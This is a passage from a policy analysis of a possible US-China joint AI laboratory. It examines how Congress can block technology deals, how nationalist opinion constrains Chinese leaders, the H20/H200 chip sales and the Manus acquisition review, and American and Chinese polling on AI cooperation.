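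Congress can make a ban on a technology deal harder to veto by adding it to the defence bill. Suppose 40 senators support the deal. They could sustain a veto of a separate bill, which takes 34 votes if all 100 senators vote. But if ten of them would rather lose the deal than the defence bill, only 30 would vote to sustain a veto of the combined bill, too few to stop the Senate from overriding it. In December 2020, President Trump vetoed the defence bill, partly over a dispute about social media companies. Both houses overrode him, the Senate by 81 to 13.

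Attaching a ban to a big bill also has a drawback, because negotiators can trade the ban away, as they did with the ZTE ban in 2018. A spending rider, which forbids officials to use public money for a specific purpose, usually lasts only a year. But once a rider is in the annual spending bill, its opponents need enough votes to remove it.

### Nuclear trade with China, 1985–1998

In April 1984, Reagan watched officials in Beijing initial a nuclear cooperation agreement that would let American companies sell reactors to China. The two governments signed it in July 1985. Critics in Congress, led by the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, pointed to reports that Chinese technicians were helping Pakistan build a bomb. China had also refused international inspection of what it bought, and its promises not to spread nuclear weapons were partly oral. According to Markey, an American ambassador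 had written down his own understanding of the new Chinese policy, and Chinese officials had reportedly nodded.

Congress approved the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China, but barred exports under it until the president certified, among other things, that the United States could verify peaceful use. The House passed the law by 307 votes to 112. Reagan's officials had accepted the wording, and he did not veto it. The agreement took legal effect that December.

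Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush issued the certification needed to put the U.S.-China nuclear cooperation agreement into effect, and Congress added a further condition after the Tiananmen killings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), President Clinton revived the agreement for Jiang Zemin's state visit in October 1997. Just before the summit, China promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. Clinton signed the certificates in January 1998, although 62 House members had written to him to object, and the congressional review period ended in March.

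The conditions seem to have helped secure China's promise on Iran, which it made when it wanted the agreement to start. But American firms lost more than a decade of business because of them, while China bought reactors from France. The delay did not visibly hurt any of the three presidents politically. Eventually, in 2007, the American company Westinghouse sold China four reactors and agreed to transfer the technology to build more.

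### Reactors for North Korea, 1994–2002

In October 1994 Clinton's negotiators promised North Korea two modern power reactors, which would be harder to use for weapons than the ones it had. The United States would also arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. In return, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. Clinton reduced his dependence on Congress by not submitting the deal as a treaty and by getting South Korea and Japan to pay for most of the reactors, but the oil still needed American money.

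Republicans won both houses of Congress 18 days after the United States signed the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea. Many of them thought Clinton was rewarding blackmail, but they did not pass a law to cancel the deal. Congress limited funding for the fuel oil promised to North Korea and required certifications before the money could be spent, and deliveries were often late. The reactors promised under the deal also contained American components that would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and in 1999 Congress set new conditions for such an agreement.

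The deal was in force when Clinton won re-election in 1996. North Korea complained about the delays, and Clinton's critics could reply that it was cheating. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea had received oil, but the reactors were barely begun and it never received them. Congress probably did not cause the collapse. Arguments over who would pay, tension between the two Koreas and North Korea's own conduct also slowed the work. But Congress could underfund the deal without a two-thirds vote, and doing so gave North Korea a reason to doubt American promises.

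### NASA and the Wolf Amendment, 2011

In November 2009 President Obama and Hu Jintao announced that their governments would discuss cooperation in space, and NASA's administrator visited China the next year. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, objected because of Chinese spying and human rights abuses. Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget, and in April 2011 he put a rider in the law that funded the government for the rest of the year. The rider barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress specifically authorized it.

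In April 2011, Congress used a spending bill to bar NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China, and Obama signed it rather than let the government shut down. His science adviser, John Holdren, still met Chinese officials that May, and the Justice Department argued that Congress could not forbid such diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office concluded that Holdren's office had broken the law, and Congress cut the office's next annual budget by about a third.

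Congress has kept renewing the rider, but in a softer form that allows cooperation if NASA certifies in advance that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The rider took a policy option away from Obama but did him little other harm. China gained nothing from NASA and built its own space station. The rider does not cover private companies or most other agencies, so it would not by itself stop them from working with Chinese partners on AI.

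### The Iran review law, 2015

Obama negotiated a non-binding deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, and planned to lift sanctions using waiver powers Congress had given him. Members of both parties demanded a say. In March 2015 Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

Obama first threatened to veto a bill that would let Congress review the nuclear deal with Iran, then accepted a milder version when it was clear that Congress would override a veto. The Senate passed that version by 98 to 1. The law barred him from lifting the sanctions while Congress reviewed the deal, but he could lift them afterwards unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval.

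That September, 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on disapproval, two short of the 60 needed, so Obama did not have to use his veto. The 42 who voted against were 25 fewer than the deal would have needed for approval as a treaty. Iran got sanctions relief, but that relief was protected only as long as the president wanted the deal. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, as the letter had warned.

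### Permissions for a joint AI laboratory

Suppose an American president and Xi Jinping agree to open an AI laboratory with sites in California and Shanghai. Researchers from both countries will study how to control advanced models, using American chips and the weights of a leading American model. Under the law as it stood in early December 2026, the laboratory would need at least these permissions:

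| What it needs | What the president could grant alone | How Congress could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in Shanghai | Export licences | A ban, or a right to review each licence |
| Model weights in Shanghai | A licence, or repeal of the control | A control written into statute |
| Controlled knowledge | Licences for dual-use know-how, including for Chinese staff in California | A ban; sharing nuclear weapons data would already need a new law |
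| Staff | Visas, and the time of most government scientists | A spending ban; the Wolf Amendment already restricts two agencies |
| Money | Private funds, or public funds already available for the purpose | Refusing to provide more |

The president's freedom to share technology is most likely to shrink soon for chips, because the pending defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act. The act would give Congress 30 days to review a licence, but after *Chadha* Congress would still have to pass a law to block it. The act's ban on selling China the best chips would limit the president more, because he could not waive it by promising Xi an exception.

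To share the model weights, the president would also need the consent of the company that owns them. The company might refuse to give its most valuable property to a rival state, even if the government allowed it.

Atomic secrecy laws would restrict some safety work. The researchers might need restricted data to test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that the nuclear agreement with China does not permit the transfer of restricted data, and American law lets the government share weapon designs only with allies. The laboratory could leave out such tests, or each country could run them separately. The Wolf Amendment creates a more awkward problem, because the White House science office would be a natural choice to coordinate the project.

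A laboratory that avoided nuclear data and ran on private money could therefore open without a vote in Congress. Fifty-five opposing senators could not stop it with a separate bill, but they could try to add a ban to the next defence bill. If the laboratory needed $500 million a year in new public money, 41 senators or a bare majority of the House could block it by refusing to approve the funding.

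This gives a president a strong reason to use private money and existing powers. But a successor could revoke the licences as easily as Trump left the Iran deal, and Beijing would know that before it sent anyone or shared anything. A statute approving the laboratory would be much harder to pass, but a later president could not repeal it alone. Members who had voted for it would also find it harder to denounce the project after a scandal. A president might reasonably start with a small, privately funded laboratory and ask Congress for a statute only after it had produced results, accepting that until then Congress could end it through any must-pass bill.

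## Nationalist opinion and Chinese leaders

A joint AI laboratory would need the consent of a Chinese leader as well as an American one. Xi Jinping does not face competitive elections or an independent legislature, but conceding to the United States can still be risky for a Chinese leader. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington and offered large trade concessions to get China into the World Trade Organization. President Clinton turned him down, and American officials published what he had offered. Critics in China accused Zhu of selling out the country, and their criticism grew harsher in May, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Zhu kept his job, and the two governments reached a deal that November.

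### How elites can punish an autocrat

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats can suffer audience costs because senior colleagues can sometimes remove them, even though voters cannot. Those colleagues need to coordinate, since anyone who moves against the leader alone is likely to be imprisoned. They have a better chance of succeeding if the leader does not personally control the secret police, and more reason to try if they would keep their own jobs under a new leader.

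The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fell this way in 1964. The plotters waited until they had the KGB and majorities in the party's leading bodies on their side, and nearly all the other top officials kept their posts. Weeks contrasted such single-party governments with "personalist" ones like Saddam Hussein's, where the leader controls both the police and appointments. Using military disputes from 1946 to 1999, she estimated that targets of threats responded with military action of their own about 27% of the time when the threat came from a democracy or a single-party state, and 48% of the time when it came from a personalist leader. Foreign governments apparently took threats from single-party states as seriously as those from democracies, though they may have had reasons unrelated to audience costs.

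China was a fairly clear single-party case in those years but is less clearly one now. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, has purged many senior generals and chairs the commission that oversees national security. By Weeks's criteria, Xi would be harder for his colleagues to punish than Zhu was.

### Protest as a signal

Ordinary citizens can also make trouble by protesting. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing uses nationalist protests to show foreign governments how determined it is. Crowds are dangerous to a one-party state because they can turn against it, and stopping them makes the government look unpatriotic. Because allowing a protest is risky, it signals that compromise would be difficult, while preventing one leaves room for a deal. Beijing let students besiege the American embassy after the Belgrade bombing. In April 2001, after an American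 spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, Beijing kept students off the streets and negotiated the American crew's release.

Public anger in China signals resolve to foreign experts, but it may not help Beijing. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 foreign policy experts, mostly in Indo-Pacific countries, about hypothetical crises with China. When Beijing had issued threats and let public anger build, the experts thought it more likely to use force and less likely to back down. But the survey also found that the anger generally moved their policy preferences in directions Beijing would not want.

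### Experiments on Chinese opinion

Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen repeated Tomz's American experiment on empty threats in China. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 3,261 Chinese adults in 2014. As in the American version, the government either stayed out of a war between two other countries or got involved and then backed down. The table gives the increase in disapproval, in percentage points, compared with staying out:

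| What the government did before backing down | United States (Tomz) | China (Li and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 16 | 12 |
| Made a show of force | 16 | 7.5 |
| Used force without losing any troops | 23 | 6.8 |
| Used force and lost troops | 32 | 13 |

An empty threat hurt the Chinese government nearly as much as an American president, but only the American penalty doubled as the crisis escalated. Li and Chen suspect that Chinese respondents gave their government some credit for showing strength. They conclude that Chinese leaders may have more room for manoeuvre than democratic ones.

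Members of the Communist Party punished the government by 6 points, compared with 11 for non-members. Li and Chen think this casts doubt on the idea that party insiders hold leaders to account. But it is weak evidence against Weeks, because the party has about 100 million members and only a tiny fraction of them could help remove a leader.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that it did not carry out. Approval also rose when they read that restraint would bring later success. A Chinese leader can therefore make tough threats and take little action, provided the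 threats are never specific. This is consistent with *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson 2023), which finds that over three decades China has tended to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when a major war was possible.

The experiment closest to a concession is in Quek and Johnston (2017), *Can China Back Down?* In 2015 they told Chinese respondents about a conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions, and tested five ways of going about it. Support rose above the level for an unexplained concession when the leader:

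- promised economic sanctions instead of force
- said that China was a peaceful nation
- pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

In the fifth version, the leader backed down because of American military threats. Support was lower than for an unexplained concession, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston warn that American attempts to force China to retreat could leave its leaders less able to back down.

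Newer research also finds that the Chinese public will accept some bargains. In a March 2026 survey reported in China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), the most common response to a hypothetical Philippine proposal was to support negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if Manila reduced its military cooperation with the United States. *Harnessing the Masses*, a doctoral dissertation with experiments on the US–China trade war, found that people weigh the economic results of a confrontation as well as their government's resolve. Support for a hawkish policy can fade, which gives leaders a reason to back down.

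### How far to trust the surveys

Many of these studies use online panels. Li and Chen's respondents came from a marketing company's pool of 2.6 million people and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. They may still be a reasonable sample of the people whose complaints reach the government. In one survey wave, about three quarters of those who disapproved said they would forward critical posts or write their own.

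Fear is a bigger problem for surveys in China than sampling. Researchers can measure its effect on answers with a list experiment, in which one group sees several harmless statements and another sees the same ones plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on any single statement. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one. Robinson and Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. In 2024 Carter, Carter and Schick found that over 90% of respondents backed the Communist Party when asked directly, but 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

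The experiments on foreign policy are still useful despite these results, because they compare groups that are equally afraid. If a third of the people who disapprove always hide it, a true 18-point increase in disapproval will show up as 12. The comparison would then understate a real audience cost but would not produce a false one. It could mislead more seriously if people were more afraid to criticize some decisions than others. Weiss and Dafoe consider in an appendix whether self-censorship weakened the effects they found. In Li and Chen's study, 41% of respondents disapproved of what the government had done, which suggests they were not very frightened, but they were asked about an imaginary invasion, which is a safer subject than the party's right to rule.

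According to *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan*, the government has also suppressed polling that showed rich people's views differed from everyone else's. The level of support in a Chinese poll is therefore more suspect than the difference in support between two versions of a question.

### The charge of selling out the country

Chinese nationalists accuse companies as well as officials of selling out the country. In May 2018, a month after the United States cut off ZTE, internet users called the computer maker Lenovo a traitor for having backed a technology favoured by the American company Qualcomm over one from Huawei in a 2016 vote on 5G standards. Lenovo's founder called on employees to defend the company's honour, and Huawei itself said Lenovo had done nothing wrong. The vote had not given the United States any technology, and few people had noticed it at the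 time, but it became a scandal because the ZTE ban had made people angry.

Officials can also treat buying American technology as a danger. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to track exported chips, and claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a "backdoor", and the regulator published no evidence of one. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that senior officials had taken offence at Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

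The suspicion was plausible given the proposals in Congress, but it was also convenient for the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

Beijing has handled the more powerful H200 similarly. In July 2026 it told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they applied and explained why they needed them. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might be below 200,000, less than a quarter of the Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved by May. Kwon (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that companies could use the chips only to train models and had to run finished models on Chinese chips. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*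 (2026).

Each company had to keep most of the H200s it was allowed to buy outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the purchases as temporary relief from a shortage of computing power for training, with self-sufficiency still the goal. Yet Beijing wants American chips to be available while it decides how many to take. When the US Senate moved to restrict chip sales in July 2026, China's embassy told Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", Chow reports.

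### The Manus review

Beijing has been stricter about Chinese technology leaving the country. Manus is an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. A start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan launched it in March 2025, and state media and Wuhan's government called it "the next DeepSeek". After the American investment firm Benchmark invested $75 million, the start-up closed its Chinese offices, dismissed most of its Chinese staff and moved to Singapore (Internet Governance Project, *Identity Engineering*, 2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the company in late December for about $2 billion.

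The commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Officials reasoned that a technology belongs to the place where engineers wrote the code and trained the algorithms, wherever the company is registered, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (2026). The National Security Commission, which Xi leads, called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as conspiratorial*. The Decoder also reports that officials summoned the two founders in March and then barred them from leaving the country.

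On 27 April China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale of Manus to Meta in a one-line statement (Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products. In June Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion and were considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September Manus was independent again under its founders, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports.

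No Chinese leader had approved the sale, so no senior official had to answer for it. The founders and Meta bore the consequences. The case still shows how Beijing might treat Chinese researchers who took their work to a laboratory in California.

### Does nationalism limit leaders or serve them?

Chinese leaders may want to compromise more often but fear being called traitors, or they may create most of the nationalism themselves and cite it when it suits them. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often tells other governments that popular nationalism limits its options, although the party has extensive means of controlling opinion. Negotiators can gain from appearing constrained at home, as Carter's did by citing the Senate in talks with Panama. Panama could check that constraint by counting senators' likely votes, but foreigners have no good way to check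 claims about public opinion in China.

Recent experiments suggest that the party can shape opinion, but not at will. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao 2025), Chinese respondents watched short videos about a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos cut the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 42%, and critical videos raised it by 58%. A government can therefore sway opinion strongly by controlling which videos circulate, but it has to keep critical ones from viewers. *Twisted Tongue* (2025) argues that propaganda may persuade less when a change of policy makes it contradict itself. It includes a survey experiment from December 2022, when China was abandoning its strict COVID controls.

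The technology cases fit the second reading better. The regulator's summons over the H20 followed a debate in Washington, and China saw no mass campaign against the chip. Song's *The Butterfly Effect After Manus Was Acquired by Meta* describes circles that reacted to the purchase mainly with congratulations, although some people had doubts. That is one observer's impression, but it makes public anger an unlikely cause of the review. Officials seem to have acted because they feared losing technology or depending on a rival. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that observers also saw the order as a bargaining chip before Xi's summit with Trump.

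Better evidence would come from the weeks before and after a concession. If nationalism limits Chinese leaders, they should mention public anger in their internal papers and concede less when an unrelated event has already angered the public. If leaders mainly use nationalism as a tool, public anger should rise after state media encourage it and fade once censors receive new instructions, and officials should talk about it more to foreigners than to each other. Researchers have some leaked censorship orders but almost no recent records of what leaders said in private. They also cannot observe the deals that leaders never proposed for fear of criticism.

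On the present evidence, public opinion probably affects how Chinese leaders make concessions more than whether they make them. Elite opinion could matter more, but outsiders know even less about it.

### If a Chinese leader offered to pool AI work

Xi could probably present a joint AI project to the public fairly easily. Two of the justifications that worked in Quek and Johnston's study, China's development and the United Nations, would suit such a project well. The greatest danger would be that the public thought American pressure had pushed him into it. An American president who boasted that chip controls had forced Beijing to negotiate might win votes at home but make the agreement harder for Xi to defend.

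The state's own policy would be the harder problem. After years of promoting self-reliance, Beijing would have to explain why Chinese engineers should now share their best work with Americans. It would also have to make an exception to the principle it applied to the sale of Manus. The security officials who objected to that sale would have stronger reasons to oppose sharing the weights of a leading Chinese model. Xi has the authority to overrule them, but a weaker successor might not. American negotiators should therefore take an objection from China's security agencies more seriously than a warning about angry citizens.

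Xi's freedom from public opinion also makes his promises less reliable, because breaking one would probably do him some political harm, but less than it would do an elected leader. In 2015 Li and Chen told another 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7 points higher when China promised troops and did not send them than when it never got involved, and 10 points higher when it sent them and then pulled out. Most of those who disapproved of the broken commitments said they worried about China's reputation. A public promise made through the United Nations would therefore bind a Chinese leader a little more than a private assurance to an American president.

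## What Americans and Chinese think of cooperating on AI

An American president would need more public support for an AI agreement than Xi would. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most Americans want cooperation with China and stricter rules for AI, but a majority also wants to ban all sales of AI chips to China. Poll questions about "cooperation" can blur together talking about the risks of AI, agreeing on limits, selling chips, and developing AI jointly, though public support for each of these differs greatly.

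### From talks to joint development

Americans give fairly friendly answers to general questions about China. In a survey conducted on 10–21 July 2026 by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy think tank, 57% of Americans favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China, and 40% preferred to limit the growth of its power (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, and the polling centre NORC similarly found that 59% wanted the US government to work more closely with China's "on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries" (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026, *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tougher approach*).

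Neither question mentioned AI, so the answers are only a rough guide to how Americans would react to talks about its risks. Talks give little away, so they should be the easiest of the four to defend. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on relations with China.

Support for international limits depends on what the limits are. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 51% said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries rather than act independently. The question did not name China, and naming it might well have lowered that figure. University of Maryland researchers found much more support for a specific treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban. They presented respondents with arguments for and against it.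 Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies who used such weapons could gain the upper hand, but 74% still favoured the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties.

This is encouraging for supporters of an AI agreement, because respondents had already heard the objection that opponents are most likely to raise. The enforcement agency may have increased support, since in an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, only 4% of Americans had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement.

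Chip sales are much less popular. *Disfavored Nation* (American Compass, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted on 1–5 May. Respondents first chose between selling AI chips to China and prohibiting their sale, then heard about a compromise of selling chips "a year or two behind the most advanced ones". In the end, 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the most advanced. Most respondents therefore opposed a compromise resembling Trump's decision, announced five months earlier, to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

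American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, and its wording of the question may have helped produce this result. The question described the United States as "far ahead of China" in chips and did not suggest that China might give anything in return.

*As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports a poll by NPR, the Chicago Council and Ipsos in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but wanted to keep a strong trading relationship with it. The American Compass survey asked what Trump should seek at his May summit with Xi. Some 66% wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation, and 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Since 58% wanted to ban all chip sales, at least 24% must have wanted both the ban and the deal, so the 66% should not be read as support for selling chips. Even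 among the "China Hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports, 55% wanted more economic cooperation.

None of these polls asked about developing AI jointly with China. The closest is a question that Gallup asked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Respondents said how the United States should develop its AI:

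- 42% preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries
- 19% preferred a smaller group of the closest allies
- 14% preferred to work independently

Americans therefore like working with partners, but Gallup asked them only about friendly ones. Joint development with China would probably be less popular than a treaty, because it would involve sharing much of what most Americans want to withhold. Support might be higher than the 9% who would sell China the best chips, since the United States could keep ownership of the chips in a shared laboratory. But a president who proposed it would still start with little public support.

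### Parties and ages

Democrats and younger adults are generally more open to China than Republicans and older adults are. In the table, the youngest group is under 30, and the older group is 65 and over in the Fox News and Pew surveys and people born between 1946 and 1964 in the American Compass survey. The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June.

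| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work more closely with China on diplomatic issues (Collitt and colleagues) | 65% | 63% | – | – |
| Coordinate AI regulation with other countries (Fox News) | about 60% | about 40% | 49% | 54% |
| Ban all AI chip sales to China (American Compass) | 50% | 67% | 39% | 69% |
| Develop AI with a broad coalition of allies (Gallup) | 58% | 30% | – | – |
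| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% | 26% | 56% |

The parties barely differ in the first row, perhaps because the phrase "policies that affect both countries" suggests a shared interest and doesn't mention giving anything up. When people had to choose between cooperating with China and limiting its power in Kafura's question, Republicans split. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, who make up 61% of Republicans, 63% favoured limiting China's power, while 57% of other Republicans favoured cooperation. Among Democrats, 72% of liberals and 64% of moderates and conservatives favoured cooperation. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* describes a similar division in a Brookings Institution survey published in December 2026, in which both parties wanted to avoid a war, but Democrats favoured cooperation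 and Republicans wanted the United States to keep its advantage.

Older Americans are much more determined than younger ones to keep chips from China, but slightly more willing to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In a Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over said regulating AI was urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. An agreement on limits might therefore appeal to older voters who would never accept a chip sale. Younger voters may be easier to persuade about chip sales, though not sales of the best chips, which only 12% of the youngest group in the American Compass survey supported. That group had 122 members, so its figures could be off by about 9 points, but the 30-point age gap in support for a total ban is too large to be chance.

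### Does fear of AI favour cooperation?

Most Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

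Whether fear of AI leads people to favour working with China depends on what they are afraid of. People who fear that an AI system will escape human control have a reason to want Chinese developers to be careful too, and perhaps to help them, while those more worried about AI being used as a weapon may fear that the Chinese government will use it that way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm autonomously.

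The American Compass survey suggests that fear of AI itself strengthens opposition to sharing it with China. The survey asked people who opposed at least some chip exports which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, while only 17% chose the argument that the United States is in a race and needs the biggest possible lead.

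Fear of AI seems to make Americans less eager to race. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed on 3–7 April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. But Change Research, which conducted that survey, had found majority support in March 2025 for slowing China's AI development. Voters can want both without contradiction, since restraint at home makes a rival's progress more worrying.

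Some polls make people choose between safety and competition, which hides how many want both. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025) describes a December poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Six months later, 77% of Americans told Pew that it was at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI, so many people who choose caution must also want the country to lead.

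American voters have favoured caution on AI for some time. TIME reported that in a June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 75% of respondents in each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" over being first. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The desire to lead may have weakened. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported majority support for US leadership in AI, but only 43% called it extremely or very important in a 2026 survey. The two surveys used different wording, so opinion may not have changed.

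America's New Majority Project ran the closest thing to an experiment on the subject. It asked people how fast the United States should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. But asking the same question twice may prompt some people to change their answer regardless of what they hear in between. A better test would randomly assign people to hear a warning about either uncontrolled AI or Chinese misuse of AI, then ask everyone about the same agreement with Beijing.

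The evidence so far suggests that fear of AI helps a president who wants limits more than one who wants to share technology.

### What Chinese respondents say

Recent surveys in China show that the public is wary of the United States but still open to cooperation. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 17% of respondents considered the United States a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment. The Chicago Council and the Carter Center, a peace organisation founded by Jimmy Carter, ran the survey between 25 April and 16 June 2025.

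The Carter Center and Emory University then surveyed 1,428 people in July and August 2025 and 2,506 between late October and 1 January 2026. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that the Chinese public held negative opinions of the United States. This is consistent with the earlier survey, because people can think badly of a country and still want some cooperation with it.

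The Chinese majority for a mixed approach is not comparable with the 57% of Americans who favour cooperation, because the Chinese respondents could choose a mixture while the Americans had to pick a side. The questions that do match concern China's role in the world rather than AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 78% of Americans think China wants to play a dominant role in the world, compared with 41% of Chinese. The Council's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 90% of Chinese and 60% of Americans wanted their own country to take an active part in world affairs.

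The gap over dominance could cause trouble for a joint project, because many Americans would suspect China of using it to get ahead and many Chinese would find that suspicion insulting. Nothing in these results suggests that the Chinese public would refuse an AI agreement outright, even allowing for people's reluctance to criticise the government in a survey.

### Why a majority may not protect a leader

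A president can lose votes over a policy that most voters support, because its opponents may care more about it than its supporters do. As an invented example, suppose that 57% of voters like an AI agreement with China and 40% dislike it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents changed their vote because of it, the president would gain about 1 point and lose 4. That net loss of 3 points would decide a close election.

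Polls rarely ask directly about cooperating with China on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but a preference is easy to state, and the question was about guardrails rather than China. The November elections give a little more evidence. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that AI was the only bright spot for Republicans in a September *New York Times*/Siena poll, in which voters trusted them slightly more than Democrats to handle it. Republicans still lost the House, which fits the view that few people vote on AI, although a small lead on one issue could never have saved them.

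Many opinions about AI are also loosely held. Pew found that 33% of Americans did not know whether the United States or China was ahead in AI. Another 36% thought China was ahead, three times as many as thought the United States was. In the Arctic experiments, Americans were least willing to make concessions that would leave their country behind, so critics could present a joint project as a surrender to the leader. Supporters could use the belief that China is ahead to argue that Americans would learn more than they taught. Voters who are unsure who is ahead have little basis for choosing between these arguments, and many would probably follow the politicians they already trust.

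The friendlier mood towards China could change too. Kafura reports that Americans' average rating of China, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 26 in 2024 to 39 in July 2026. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) had already found a majority for cooperation the previous summer. Its *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China* (2026) links some of the change to a generation that grew up with Chinese social media and culture, which suggests that part of it will last. But a rise of 13 points in two years is too fast for generational change alone to explain, and a spy scandal or a crisis over Taiwan could reverse much of it.

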